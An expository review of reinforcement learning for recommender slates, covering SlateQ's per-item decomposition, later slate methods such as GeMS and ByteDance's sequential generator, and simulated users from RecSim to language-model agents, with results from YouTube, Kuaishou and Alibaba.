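The number of possible slates causes three problems. A service can't show every slate even once to users in a given state, although Q-learning needs repeated trials of each action (exploration). If the system stores a separate value for each slate, what it learns about one slate doesn't carry over to another that shares nine of its ten items (generalization). And to serve each page, the system must find the slate with the highest Q-value, often within tens of milliseconds (maximization).

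Sunehag and colleagues formalized the problem in 2015 as a "slate MDP" and offered three methods. Two assume that the system can directly execute any single item, which for a recommender would mean forcing someone to watch a particular video. The third keeps a Q-value for each whole slate, so it does not solve the first two problems.

### From the slate's value to the items' values

Ie and colleagues make two assumptions:

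- **Single choice.** The user picks exactly one item from each slate. To allow for users who pick nothing, every slate includes an extra "null item".
- **Only the choice matters.** The reward and the next state depend on the item the user picks, and not on the other items that were on the slate.

The first assumption suits YouTube fairly well because people play one video at a time. If someone returns to the page for another video, the system logs a new choice in a new state. The second is more of an approximation because, as Ie and colleagues acknowledge, a thumbnail can make a user curious about a topic even if they don't click on it.

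Write P(i | s, A) for the probability that a user in state s picks item i from slate A. Under the first assumption, the slate's expected reward is an average over the possible picks, and so is the probability of each next state:

r(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) r(s, A, i)

P(s, A, s′) = Σ P(i | s, A) P(s, A, i, s′)

The second assumption removes A from the last term of each line, since only i matters once the user has picked it. Substituting both lines into the Bellman equation and collecting the terms for each item gives

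Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) [ r(s, i) + γ Σ P(s, i, s′) V(s′) ]

Nothing inside the brackets depends on the slate. Call that quantity q(s, i), the long-run value of item i if the user picks it. Then

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) q(s, i)

A slate's Q-value is therefore the sum of its items' long-run values, each multiplied by the chance that the user picks that item. The other items on the page affect only those chances. With a thousand items, the system has to learn a thousand values for each state instead of 10³⁰.

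To learn them, the system waits for a pick. Suppose the user picks item i, earns reward r and arrives in state s′, where the system shows slate A′. The update is

q(s, i) ← q(s, i) + η [ r + γ Σ P(j | s′, A′) q(s′, j) − q(s, i) ]

with the sum running over the items j on the next slate. This is a form of SARSA, an algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. It estimates values under the policy that produced the data, so serving the best slates according to those values amounts to one round of policy iteration. Full Q-learning replaces A′ with the best possible slate in s′, so the training program has to solve the maximization problem at every update. Ie and colleagues show that both versions converge to the correct slate values under the two assumptions and the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration.

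The choice probabilities have to come from somewhere else. This is less of a burden than it sounds, because most services already predict clicks.

### Building the slate

Ie and colleagues mostly use a choice model from economics, the conditional logit. Each item has an appeal v, and the user picks an item with a probability equal to its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on the slate, including the null item. If the null item has appeal v₀ and value 0, a slate is worth

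Σ vᵢqᵢ / (v₀ + Σ vᵢ)

Adding an item changes the denominator and so lowers the chance of every other pick. Retailers face the same problem when they decide which products to stock, and they have a known solution. Let xᵢ be 1 if item i is on the slate and 0 if it isn't. Allowing fractional values of xᵢ doesn't change the best attainable value, so the problem becomes continuous. The remaining difficulty is the fraction. Setting t = 1 / (v₀ + Σ xᵢvᵢ) and yᵢ = xᵢt turns it into a linear program:

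maximize Σ yᵢvᵢqᵢ, subject to tv₀ + Σ yᵢvᵢ = 1, Σ yᵢ = kt and 0 ≤ yᵢ ≤ t

where k is the number of items on the slate. Standard software solves such programs exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of items.

There are two quicker methods. Top-k gives each item the score vᵢqᵢ and takes the k highest. Greedy construction fills one slot at a time, each time adding the item that gives the partial slate the highest value. Neither always finds the best slate, as this example from the paper shows:

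| Item | Appeal v | Long-run value q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Null item | 1 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0.8 |
| b₁ and b₂ | 1 each | 1 each |

For a slate of two, top-k picks a, which scores 1.6, and then one b, which scores 1. Greedy construction also starts with a, because a alone is worth 1.6/3, or about 0.53, while a b alone is worth 0.5. Both methods produce a slate worth (1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65, but a slate of the two b items is worth more, at 2/3, or about 0.67.

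The reason is that a takes picks away from something better. An item's contribution to the best slate is its appeal multiplied by the amount by which its value exceeds that slate's average outcome. Here that average is 2/3, so a contributes 2 × (0.8 − 2/3), or about 0.27, while each b contributes about 0.33.

The loss in this example is small, but top-k can do much worse. Suppose the slate has one slot and the null item has an appeal of 0.01. Item a has appeal 0.01 and value 1, and item b has appeal 1 and value 0.02. Top-k ranks b higher, with a score of 0.02 against 0.01, but showing b is worth about 0.02 and showing a is worth 0.5. Ie and colleagues note that the ratio between the value of the best slate and the value of top-k's slate can be arbitrarily large.

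The first example also shows that the conditional logit can overvalue near-duplicates. If b₁ and b₂ were nearly the same video, adding b₂ would attract almost no additional users, yet under this model it raises the chance of a pick from 1/2 to 2/3. If b₂ added nothing, the "optimal" slate would be worth only 0.5, less than the slate that top-k and greedy construction chose.

### Simulated users with a limited amount of time

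Ie and colleagues first tested SlateQ on simulated users in an early version of RecSim. Of the 20 document topics, 14 contain mostly low-quality documents and 6 contain mostly high-quality ones. At each step, the recommender receives ten random documents and shows the user three of them. Users can see a document's topic but not its quality before they pick it, so they choose based on their interest in the topic.

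Each user starts with 200 units of time, which the recommender can't observe. A page from which the user picks nothing uses up half a unit. A document with a quality of 0 uses up 4 units, one with a quality of 1 uses up about 2.9, and one with a quality of −1 uses up about 5.1. Good documents therefore make the session longer, but a myopic recommender doesn't take that into account.

| Training | How it builds slates for users | Cumulative reward | Average quality |
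| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | At random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | Top-k | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| Myopic | Greedy | 166.3 | −0.55 |
| SARSA | Top-k | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SARSA | Greedy | 172.1 | −0.39 |
| Q-learning with optimal slates | Top-k | 169.0 | −0.49 |
| Q-learning with optimal slates | Greedy | 173.8 | −0.34 |
| Q-learning with optimal slates | Linear program | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best version scored 5 percent higher than the myopic recommender. SARSA with top-k, the version that later ran on YouTube, scored 1.3 percent higher. Careful slate building helped only the systems that plan ahead, probably because top-k already does what a myopic system needs. All documents have the same length and therefore the same immediate value, so a myopic system only has to maximize the chance that the user picks one.

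Small gaps in this table don't mean much. In another experiment with the same number of topics, candidates and slots, SARSA with top-k scored 170.7 instead of 168.4, a difference larger than its lead over the myopic system. That experiment compared SlateQ with ordinary Q-learning on whole slates, which had to learn values for 1,140 combinations of topics. Ordinary Q-learning scored 164.2 and took about six times as long to train. It recommended slightly better documents than SlateQ but didn't balance quality well against what users wanted to pick.

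The system can also lengthen sessions by changing what users like. In the simulator, each document a user consumes shifts their interest in its topic up or down, and existing interests tend to grow stronger. A policy can therefore accept less engagement time now to move a user toward topics with better documents. Ie and colleagues built this in deliberately so that planning ahead would have a benefit. It looks benign here because better documents make sessions longer, but if poor documents did, the same training would move users' interests toward them.

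SlateQ also depends on the choice model, so Ie and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong. They kept training with the conditional logit but had the simulated users read down the page, with attention falling by 35 percent at each position. SlateQ still beat the myopic system, with a best score of 167.6 against 163.6. But exact slate building barely helped. Switching from top-k to the linear program when serving raised the score from 167.5 to 167.6, compared with 169.0 to 174.6 when the choice model was right. SARSA did slightly better than Q-learning when both used top-k throughout, perhaps because Q-learning selects slates during training that exploit the model's mistakes.

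### Three weeks on the YouTube homepage

YouTube's production ranker scored videos by combining predictions, including one of immediate engagement. For the live test, Ie and colleagues replaced that prediction with a long-run value learned by SARSA and kept the others. Both versions used the same neural network design and input features. The test is therefore better evidence about the effect of a longer horizon than the live tests of the policy gradient, in which each control was a recent version of the same model.

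The long-run value covered a user's visits up to a fixed number of days, which the paper doesn't disclose. Because visits can be minutes or days apart, the system discounted by time instead of by visit. A reward at time t₂ counted relative to one at t₁ by the factor

γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, a reward two days later counts for 81 percent, however many visits happen in between. This fixes the problem in the earlier video example, where counting each visit as one step hid the empty day between visits. A video that brings someone back sooner now gets a higher value.

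As a shortcut, the live version rescaled the predicted click rates to add up to 1 when it calculated the value of the next page, which in effect assumed that the user would pick something. This removed the null item from training, along with some information about pages that interest no one.

A small share of users received the new ranking for three weeks. Their engagement was significantly higher than the control group's throughout, but the size of the gain appears only in a chart. The gain came from the top of the page, where the first three positions account for about 95 percent of engagement. SlateQ was trained to increase engagement, so the test shows that it increased its target on real users. Ie and colleagues do not report retention or any measure of satisfaction.

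### Better models of how people choose

Some later work still assumes that the user makes a single choice but models that choice more realistically. *Unified Slate and Top-k User Modeling Under the Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2026) uses a mixture of logit models, each representing different tastes. A mixture can handle the two near-identical videos because mostly the same people like both. But the slate is harder to build, because each set of tastes has its own denominator and a single substitution no longer turns the problem into a linear program.

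The standard logit also leaves out the time users spend looking at the page. In *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2025), each item takes some time to assess, and the state includes how much time the user has left. An appealing item may not be worth showing if it takes too long to assess. Chakrabarty and Pal tested this with shopping data from Alibaba but invented the assessment times and time limits. Their model still allows at most one click per slate. Planning ahead increased the number of items that fit into the user's time. Its effect on clicks was mostly insignificant, apart from a gain for users with short or medium time limits.

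### Slates as points in a learned space

Other methods don't assume that a user chooses only one item from the page. Deffayet and colleagues, at Naver Labs Europe and the University of Amsterdam, developed one called GeMS, which needs no choice model and allows for clicks on any number of items.

GeMS starts by training a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses a logged slate and its clicks into a short list of numbers, 16 or 32 in the experiments, and the decoder turns those numbers back into a slate. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but it also pushes the lists toward a single smooth distribution, so that small changes to the numbers produce small changes to the slate. Deffayet and colleagues then freeze the decoder and train an actor-critic whose action is the list of numbers. The decoder converts this list into a slate by picking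 the most likely item for each slot. This lets the system search a space of 16 or 32 dimensions instead of comparing 10²⁹ slates.

GeMS was tested in six simulated environments with a thousand items and slates of ten. Users who clicked too often on one topic lost interest in it for five pages. In the first environment, GeMS averaged 305 clicks over 100 pages and SlateQ 207, even though SlateQ had access to the true click model. When users also disliked pages dominated by one topic, the gap widened to 254 clicks against 119. In these tests, SlateQ ran in its weaker version, which uses top-k slates, and the simulated users violated its main assumption.

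A simpler policy, in the style of YouTube's candidate generator, also did better than SlateQ, averaging 248 clicks in the first environment. Deffayet and colleagues argue that the policy's two assumptions, that users click at most one item on a page and that items don't influence each other, contradict each other unless every item is equally likely to get a click. The policy was competitive anyway, although its training was unstable.

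Planning accounted for much of GeMS's score. It averaged 305 clicks with γ = 0.8 but only 194 with γ = 0. However, Deffayet and colleagues designed the boredom rule to penalize short-sighted recommendations, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about real users.

GeMS needs a lot of data. Its autoencoder was trained on 100,000 logged sessions in which a program that knew users' true tastes chose half of the items and the rest were random, which makes these logs more informative than most real ones. The actor-critic then trained on another 100,000 simulated sessions, and Deffayet and colleagues acknowledge that training on real users would be too expensive and risky. GeMS also can't recommend new items until someone retrains its frozen decoder.

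Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, developed a method that copes better with new items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration and Regularization of the Latent Action Space in Recommendation*, call the policy's output a hyper-action. It is also a list of numbers, but it doesn't go through a decoder. The system calculates a similar list for each item from the item's features, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and shows the items with the highest totals. A new video can take part as soon as its features are known. (Kuaishou's work on return time uses a related device, in which the numbers are weights in a ranking formula.)

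The difficulty is that the policy chooses a hyper-action but the user responds to a slate, and many hyper-actions lead to the same slate. Liu and colleagues therefore train the critic on the slate the user saw, represented by the average of its items' lists of numbers. They penalize hyper-actions that are far from that average, and they also train the policy to predict the user's response to each item, as an ordinary recommender does.

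In simulators that Liu and colleagues trained on three public datasets, this method earned 6, 1 and 3 percent more cumulative reward than the best alternative. In all three cases that alternative was supervised learning, which doesn't plan ahead. On the two datasets with thousands of items, the other reinforcement learning methods did worse than supervised learning. Performance fell when Liu and colleagues removed either the penalty or the response prediction. At least part of the method's success therefore comes from making reinforcement learning more like supervised learning.

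The hyper-action method does not assume that the user chooses a single item, and it needs no choice model, but it still picks items independently once the policy has chosen a hyper-action. The critic's average also ignores the order of items in the slate. The method's advantage may not extend to other settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) compares it with TD3, a standard actor-critic that the hyper-action method had beaten in all three of Liu's simulators. With slates of four, TD3 earned a total reward of 35.1 and the hyper-action method 29.0. The paper's new method lets the size of the slate vary. It showed 3.8 items on average and scored 62 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14 for TD3, but its total reward was only 28.0.

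### One item at a time

A system can also fill a page one slot at a time, which lets it account for any interaction between items. In 2017 Metz and colleagues did this with Q-learning by treating each slot as a separate step. Each step then has only as many actions as there are items, but the number of states grows very large because every partly filled page is a state. Another sequential version of Q-learning, from 2019, needs a pass through a neural network for every item in every slot. Deffayet and colleagues left it out of their comparison because, with ten slots and a thousand items, it needs 10,000 passes for each page.

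Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, object that even when a policy replaces the Q-values, sequential generation is slow and imposes an order on choices that may not have one. They instead use a diffusion model, which starts with every slot blank and fills the slots in over several rounds, in no fixed order. The probability of a diffusion model's output is hard to calculate, and a policy gradient needs it, so training relies on approximations. The researchers mention slates as an application but ran their experiments on DNA design, Atari games and simulated football. *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (2026) is similarly general. It deals with rules about which combinations the system may choose, which SlateQ leaves to the slate-building step.

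ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, nevertheless deployed sequential generation for online shopping. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a policy that fills a page with products, short videos, livestreams and advertisements. During training, the policy generates 32 slates for the same request. A separate reward model, trained on logs to predict a whole slate's clicks, orders and sales, scores all 32. Training then makes the higher-scoring slates more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The reward model can be large because it does not run while a customer is waiting.

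This drops SlateQ's assumptions for immediate rewards, since the reward model scores all the items on the page together and in order. Choosing the items in sequence seems to matter. A version that filled all slots at once scored 54 percent below the old system's slates on predicted sales, while the sequential version scored 29 percent above them. The policy was too slow at first, taking about 900 milliseconds per request. Engineering work made it nearly 17 times faster, and the complete stage now takes 13 percent less time than the system it replaced.

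The drawback is that training depends on the reward model, because the log contains no responses to the new slates that the policy generates. ByteDance compared two versions in the same live test. A policy trained on a single reward model had a predicted sales gain of 34 percent and an actual gain of 1.4 percent. The other policy was trained on the average of three models, minus a small penalty where they disagreed. Its predicted gain was lower, at 29 percent, but its actual gain was higher, at 2.6 percent. The predictions and the live results measure somewhat different things, but this reversal would be expected if the first policy had learned to exploit errors in its reward model.

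To estimate long-term value, *OneTrans-GSR* returns to SlateQ's approach. Customers who buy again within 14 days are too rare to train a model of whole slates, so the system estimates each item separately and adds up the results. Each item's estimate is the chance of a click, times the chance that the click leads to a purchase, times the chance that the customer then buys again. This again assumes that a customer chooses at most one item from a slate. ByteDance checked the assumption against its logs and found that 98.3 percent of slates get at most one click and 99.99 percent at most one purchase. These shares include slates with no clicks, so among slates with at least one click, over 1.7 percent must have more than one.

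In a week-long A/B test, the share of customers who bought again within 14 days rose by 2 percent relative to the old system. The test replaced the whole page-building stage, so the gain may have little to do with the repurchase estimate. In offline tests, removing that estimate lowered predicted clicks and sales but raised predicted orders. The policy also plans only from one slot to the next. It doesn't model how today's page changes the customer's state at the next visit, and it accounts for the future only through the predicted chance of another purchase.

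## Simulated users for training and testing, from 2019 to language-model agents

Most of the evidence for SlateQ, GeMS and the hyper-action method comes from simulated users. A service that let a policy learn by trial and error on its own customers would lose some of them before the policy performed well. A half-trained recommender also collects undesirable data, which then distort its further training, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *KuaiSim*.

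Logs are cheaper, so despite their gaps researchers have often tested policies on them by hiding the end of each user's history and checking whether the policy recommends the next item. In 2022 Deffayet and colleagues, who later developed GeMS, argued that this test is unsuitable for reinforcement learning. It can't show the benefits of planning ahead, because it penalizes a policy for departing from the log even when the policy passes up a likely click to gain a later visit. It can also hide serious faults in policies trained offline, because it doesn't show where those policies would lead a user after the first few recommendations.

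The remaining options are off-policy estimates, such as the doubly robust estimate, and simulators. Few simulators have all four parts needed to train a policy for long-term value: a choice model, a rule for how each experience changes the user's interests or satisfaction, a rule for when the user leaves, and a rule for when they come back.

### Users written by hand

In 2019, Google released RecSim, a toolkit for writing simulated users, described in *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019). A document model generates items with features such as topic and quality, and a user model generates users with interests, satisfaction and a time budget. A choice model simulates the user's choice from the recommended slate, and a transition model then updates the user. The developer decides which features the recommender can observe. SlateQ's test environment is one configuration of these parts.

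A tutorial, RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), builds another. Each document has a "kaleness" k between 0 (pure chocolate) and 1 (pure kale). Chocolate attracts more clicks and holds attention longer, but it lowers satisfaction over time, while kale raises it. The chance that a user picks a document is proportional to e^(1−k), so they are about 2.7 times as likely to pick pure chocolate as pure kale. After each document, two formulas update the user:

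x ← βx + 2(k − ½) + noise

satisfaction = 1 / (1 + e^(−τx))

Here x is a running balance of kale over chocolate, β is the share of that balance that carries over to the next step, and τ is the user's sensitivity. Users spend more time on a document when they are more satisfied. The session has a fixed length, so users do not leave early or decide when to return.

Whether kale ever overtakes chocolate depends on τ, as an invented example shows. In it, chocolate holds a fully satisfied user for 10 minutes and kale for 6, these times are proportional to satisfaction, β is 0.9, and there is no noise. A user who starts at x = 0 spends 5 minutes on a first chocolate document or 3 minutes on a first kale document. With τ = 0.1, a long diet of chocolate lowers satisfaction to 0.27 and a long diet of kale raises it to 0.73, so chocolate eventually holds the user for 2.7 minutes per document and kale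 for 4.4. Kale's running total moves ahead at the 18th document. A recommender that had to choose one diet permanently would choose chocolate at γ = 0.9 and kale at γ = 0.95. With τ = 0.02, the times settle at 4.5 minutes for chocolate and 3.3 for kale. Chocolate is then ahead at every step, so even a longer horizon doesn't favor kale.

Even where kale is better, a policy may fail to learn this, because the signals are noisy and satisfaction changes so slowly that one recommendation hardly affects the Q-value. Mladenov and colleagues studied this problem in RecSim in 2019 and tried making the recommender repeat the same kind of document for several steps, which increases the difference between choices. Ie and colleagues reported that the learned policy became almost as good as one that could observe satisfaction directly.

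Another RecSim experiment gave users fixed but hidden interests. In one version, those interests influenced choices much more than document quality did. UCB1, a bandit algorithm that tries out topics whose appeal is still uncertain, got clicks on 25.2 percent of its recommendations, compared with 23.3 percent for deep Q-learning and 17.6 percent for a recommender that served the average user's tastes without exploring. Exploring made almost no difference in a second version, where interests mattered less and the click rates were 9.8, 9.6 and 9.6 percent, respectively.

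Ie and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They "do not expect policies learned in simulation to be deployed", and they advise against using RecSim's ready-made environments as general benchmarks. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that RecSim's users and items are too simple and that a developer can hardly choose realistic distributions for them without enough data. This is a fair objection to using RecSim for forecasts, but it matters less when checking whether an algorithm can handle a delayed effect deliberately built into the simulation.

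RecoGym, which Rohde and colleagues released in 2018, simulates online shoppers who alternate between browsing on their own and seeing recommendations. Ie and colleagues note that it doesn't allow changes in the user's state. It therefore suits bandits, and a policy gains nothing by planning to change the user.

RecSim's successor, *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), lets developers fit some of these guesses to data. The simulator can calculate how probable a logged sequence of events is under its own rules, so a developer can adjust the parameters step by step to make the log as probable as possible. In one test, a simulated user's satisfaction rose when the best item on a page was better than the best item on the previous page, and fell when it was worse. Users with very low satisfaction almost stopped picking items, which amounts to leaving. The fitting method recovered each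 user's hidden interests and sensitivity, but the data came from a program with the same structure as the model, which is not the case with real logs.

RecSim NG can also simulate creators who make more items as their audience grows. This lets it include the catalog effects that Su and colleagues measured, which a single-user model leaves out.

### Users learned from logs

Virtual Taobao imitates shoppers who use the search engine of Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese retail site. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained it on hundreds of millions of customer records.

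Shi and colleagues first needed a supply of simulated customers with search requests. To create them, they used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates customers and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The standard version mostly produced the most common kinds of customer, so they added a reward for variety and a penalty for departing from the real mix of customer types.

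Next they needed behavior. Predicting each logged action from the situation before it works badly over a sequence, because small errors add up and soon put the simulated customer in situations that the log doesn't contain. Shi and colleagues used adversarial imitation instead:

1. A simulated search engine shows a page of products to a simulated customer.
2. The customer buys, turns the page or leaves, and the session continues until it ends.
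3. A discriminator compares these sessions with real ones.
4. The customer and the engine both receive a higher reward when the discriminator can't tell their sessions from real ones, and the cycle starts again.

The engine learns alongside the simulated customer because all the real sessions took place under one version of Taobao's engine. A simulated customer trained only against that version might behave unrealistically when the engine changed, which is when a simulator is useful.

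Shi and colleagues then trained a search policy on the simulated customers and tested it on the real site, where it earned over 2 percent more revenue than conventional supervised learning. The result is direct evidence that training on simulated users can help with real ones, but it shows little about long horizons, because the policy could look ahead over the pages of one search at most. Its reward was 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. Turning a page didn't change the engine's state, and after a purchase or an exit the next customer came from the same distribution, whatever the engine had shown.

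KuaiSim has all four rules. Zhao and colleagues built it from KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou that includes users' responses to randomly chosen videos. They used a version with 27,077 users, 7,551 videos and 1.4 million interactions, and treated each day as one session.

A neural network reads the user's profile and history and predicts clicks, likes and other responses, with lower chances of a positive response when the videos on a slate resemble one another. Each response then becomes part of the history. Users start a session with a stock of patience, which unsatisfying recommendations use up faster, and they leave when it gets too low. The simulator then calculates the probability that the user comes back the next day:

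p = personal tendency + λ₁ × immediate reward + λ₂ × general tendency

The same probability p applies on every later day until the user returns. A return on day d therefore has probability (1−p)^(d−1) p, and the average gap is 1/p days. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the average gap from 2 days to about 1.7. Gaps in the Kuaishou data follow this pattern. Hardly any are longer than ten days, which is where the simulator cuts them off.

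The data support the shape of that curve, but the effect of recommendations on p is an assumption. The formula makes users return sooner after recommendations that earned a high reward that day. A KuaiSim user therefore can't engage heavily one day and then stay away for a week as a result, except indirectly, because a network estimates the user's personal tendency partly from their history. This makes the simulator poorly suited to testing whether a policy gives up engagement now for a return later.

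Zhao and colleagues used KuaiSim to compare three methods for shortening return time. RLUR, Kuaishou's own method, brought simulated users back after 1.89 days on average, compared with 2.01 for TD3 and 2.04 for a simple search over settings. To check KuaiSim's realism, they measured how well it predicts clicks. Given one video that a user clicked and one that they didn't, it ranks the clicked one higher 72 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 69 percent for four older simulators rebuilt on the same data. They didn't compare how well the simulators predict when users leave or return. Zhao and colleagues also cite the higher reward earned by policies trained with KuaiSim as evidence in its favor, but simulated users who were too easy to please could produce the same result.

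### Language models as users

A language model can read a film's description and react to it without any training on the service's logs. Agent4Rec uses language-model agents that look through film recommendations page by page. In *SUBER*, Corecco, Piatti and colleagues built an environment of this kind specifically for reinforcement learning, because the live interaction data needed for training are scarce and expensive. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses a similar page-by-page setup for films, games, books and online shopping.

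Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare nine simulators, including their own, in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*. They report that the developers of Agent4Rec and SUBER checked those simulators against offline data and individual cases, and that only Virtual Taobao, of the nine, was evaluated online.

Their own system, A/B Agent, runs on a mock movie site with posters, a home page and a page for each film. A language model summarizes a real person's ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, into a profile. The agent sees five films at a time from a recommender's top 20 and can click, turn the page, watch, rate or leave. It also looks up films from the person's past whose descriptions or posters resemble those on the screen. Every action adds to its fatigue by

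F = C [ φ_max − (φ_max − φ_min)(ι − ι_min) / (ι_max − ι_min) ]

where C depends on the action and ι is the agent's interest in the page. The cost falls from Cφ_max on the dullest page to Cφ_min on the most interesting one. In one example, an agent that has used up 25.4 of its 30 units meets *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is older than the films it prefers, and leaves. The system has no rule for when an agent comes back.

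Zhang and colleagues had agents based on three language models try out five recommenders:

| Recommender | Clicks, GPT-4o | Clicks, GPT-4o-mini | Clicks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recall on held-out data | NDCG on held-out data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23.3% | 8.7% | 29.1% | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Most popular | 30.8% | 18.9% | 45.2% | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| FM | 36.4% | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.035 | 0.099 |
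| AFN | 43.0% | 28.5% | 53.1% | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| DeepFM | 44.5% | 28.9% | 54.2% | 0.043 | 0.113 |

Recall is the share of a user's held-out films that appear in the top 20, and NDCG gives more weight to those near the top. All three language models ranked the recommenders in the same order as recall. The order was also the same on a second dataset, of fashion products from Amazon.

Zhang and colleagues label the last two columns "Real-World", but they come from held-out logs, the kind of test that Deffayet and colleagues criticized, and not from a live experiment. Most of the ranking is also easy to get right, since a random recommender ought to lose. A simulator would be useful for choosing between the two best systems, which are close, but recall favors DeepFM while NDCG favors AFN. The size of the differences is also unreliable, since DeepFM gets 1.9 times as many clicks as random choice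 from GPT-4o and 3.3 times as many from GPT-4o-mini. Newer language models may imitate people better, but only a comparison with live results could establish that.

The agents' behavior was somewhat useful as training data. Adding 1,884 simulated viewing records to about 700,000 real examples raised DeepFM's accuracy at ranking films from 0.7520 to 0.7542, on the same scale as KuaiSim's 72 percent. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tried gained less when the agents couldn't see the posters.

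### Why a good score in simulation can mislead

A long-horizon policy often wins in a simulator because of what the developers assumed about satisfaction, habit and changing taste. In the chocolate and kale example, changing τ alone reverses the outcome. The boredom rule in GeMS's simulator also favored planning. The same caution applies to simulations in which a recommender manipulates its users, because the developer chooses how far their tastes can move.

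Training makes the problem worse because a policy that trains long enough finds situations where simulated users respond more favorably than real ones. Shi and colleagues saw this with Virtual Taobao, where a powerful algorithm could do well in simulation but poorly on the real site. The simulation was more accurate for policies similar to the old engine's, but they point out that such policies bring little improvement. As a compromise, they discouraged unusually large actions, where an action is a list of numbers that controls how the engine sorts products.

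An uncertainty penalty is a more general remedy. The developer trains several simulators on the same logs and lowers the predicted reward wherever they disagree, so that the policy has less to gain in poorly understood situations. ByteDance's slate policy did better with live users when it had such a penalty. The penalty can't catch mistakes that all the simulators share. It also discourages policies that differ a lot from the old one, which may well include those with a much longer horizon.

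Randomized datasets such as KuaiRand record how users respond to randomly chosen videos, so developers can check a choice model on parts of the catalog that ordinary logs rarely cover. These data still don't show how a person would change after three months under a different policy, which a simulator's rules for satisfaction and return visits must predict.

### Checking simulations against live tests

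The most direct way to check a simulator is to run it on a policy that real users have also tried. Google did this for YouTube Music's sign-up, where new users pick artists they like from a scrolling list that adapts to their choices. Live tests are risky here because people sign up only once, so a bad first impression is hard to repair. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues built simulated users from the records of people who had already signed up.

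They treated the artists each person played most in the first weeks after signing up as that person's true taste. One neural network learned to generate lists of such artists. A second learned from old sign-up sessions how someone with a given taste responds to each artist, including whether they select it and whether they stop there. The simulated users then signed up through YouTube Music's production software, with their data kept separate from real users' data.

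For the first test, the networks trained only on sessions from the old policy. The new policy favored artists that the user seemed likely to select. The table gives the change from the old policy, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Test | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
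| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the launch results than the live experiment did, and its intervals were narrower. However, Hsu and colleagues explain that adding simulated users reduces random variation in the result but not errors in the model itself. A badly wrong simulator with a million users would still produce very narrow intervals around an incorrect estimate.

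They also used simulation to choose among policies. They simulated three new models for predicting selections and sent only the best one to a live test. Its predicted gain in the selection rate was 1.15 percent and its live gain was 2.06 percent, and Google launched it.

In a further experiment they varied λ, the weight that the policy gives to covering a wide range of artists, and compared three settings in a large live test. The changes are relative to the existing policy, with λ = 0.1:

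| Measure | Source | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artists selected | Simulation | +0.07% | +0.84% | +2.35% |
| Artists selected | Large live test | −0.12% | +0.75% | +0.79% |
| Artists shown | Simulation | +0.75% | +0.47% | +0.50% |
| Artists shown | Large live test | −0.29% | −0.29% | +0.30% |

For artists selected, the simulation ranked the three settings in the same order as the live test. But a random guess would match that order one time in six, and all the differences are smaller than the margins of error. When Hsu and colleagues divided the live data into three smaller experiments, only one gave the same order. For artists shown, the simulation had its largest increase at λ = 0.001, where the live test had a decrease.

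These results are encouraging for choosing which policies to test live, but they cover a single sign-up session and don't test whether the simulator can predict if users return the next week. Hsu and colleagues also attribute the accuracy partly to the new policies being fairly similar to the old one. A simulator of retention would need a similar check against A/B tests long enough to measure it.

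They also point out a risk in using simulation to choose which policies to test live. A live test will expose the mistake if the simulator overrates a policy, but nobody tests a good policy that it underrates, so that mistake goes unnoticed and development drifts toward whatever the simulator predicts well. They recommend live-testing some policies that look poor in simulation, more often where the simulator's predictions are less certain.

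## Rewarding the user's return: Kuaishou and the use of return time, from 2017

The rewards for the policies at YouTube and in most simulators came from clicks, watch time and other activity during a visit. With a longer horizon, the total reward only included more of that activity. A more direct way to train for later visits is to include the user's return to the service in the objective.

*Returning is Believing* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) used a contextual bandit to recommend news while accounting for whether readers would come back. An ordinary bandit assumes that the reader will return whatever it recommends. The paper's method instead estimates the risk of losing a reader from their responses to earlier recommendations. It then chooses an article based on the chance of a click now, the clicks expected if the reader returns, and how much it would learn from showing an article whose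 appeal is uncertain. A dull article therefore risks losing clicks from future visits as well as the current one.

Wu and colleagues also analyzed their algorithm's regret, which is the number of clicks by which it falls short of the best possible policy over a given period. They proved that, with high probability, this regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss shrinks toward zero. The regret of a recommender that ignores return behavior grows in proportion to time, so it keeps losing clicks at a steady rate however much data it collects. The proof holds within their model, where returns matter only because they bring more clicks. The model also assumes that the mix of available articles stays the same, as *PrefRec* (2022) points out. On logs from Yahoo's front page, the algorithm beat several other online methods.

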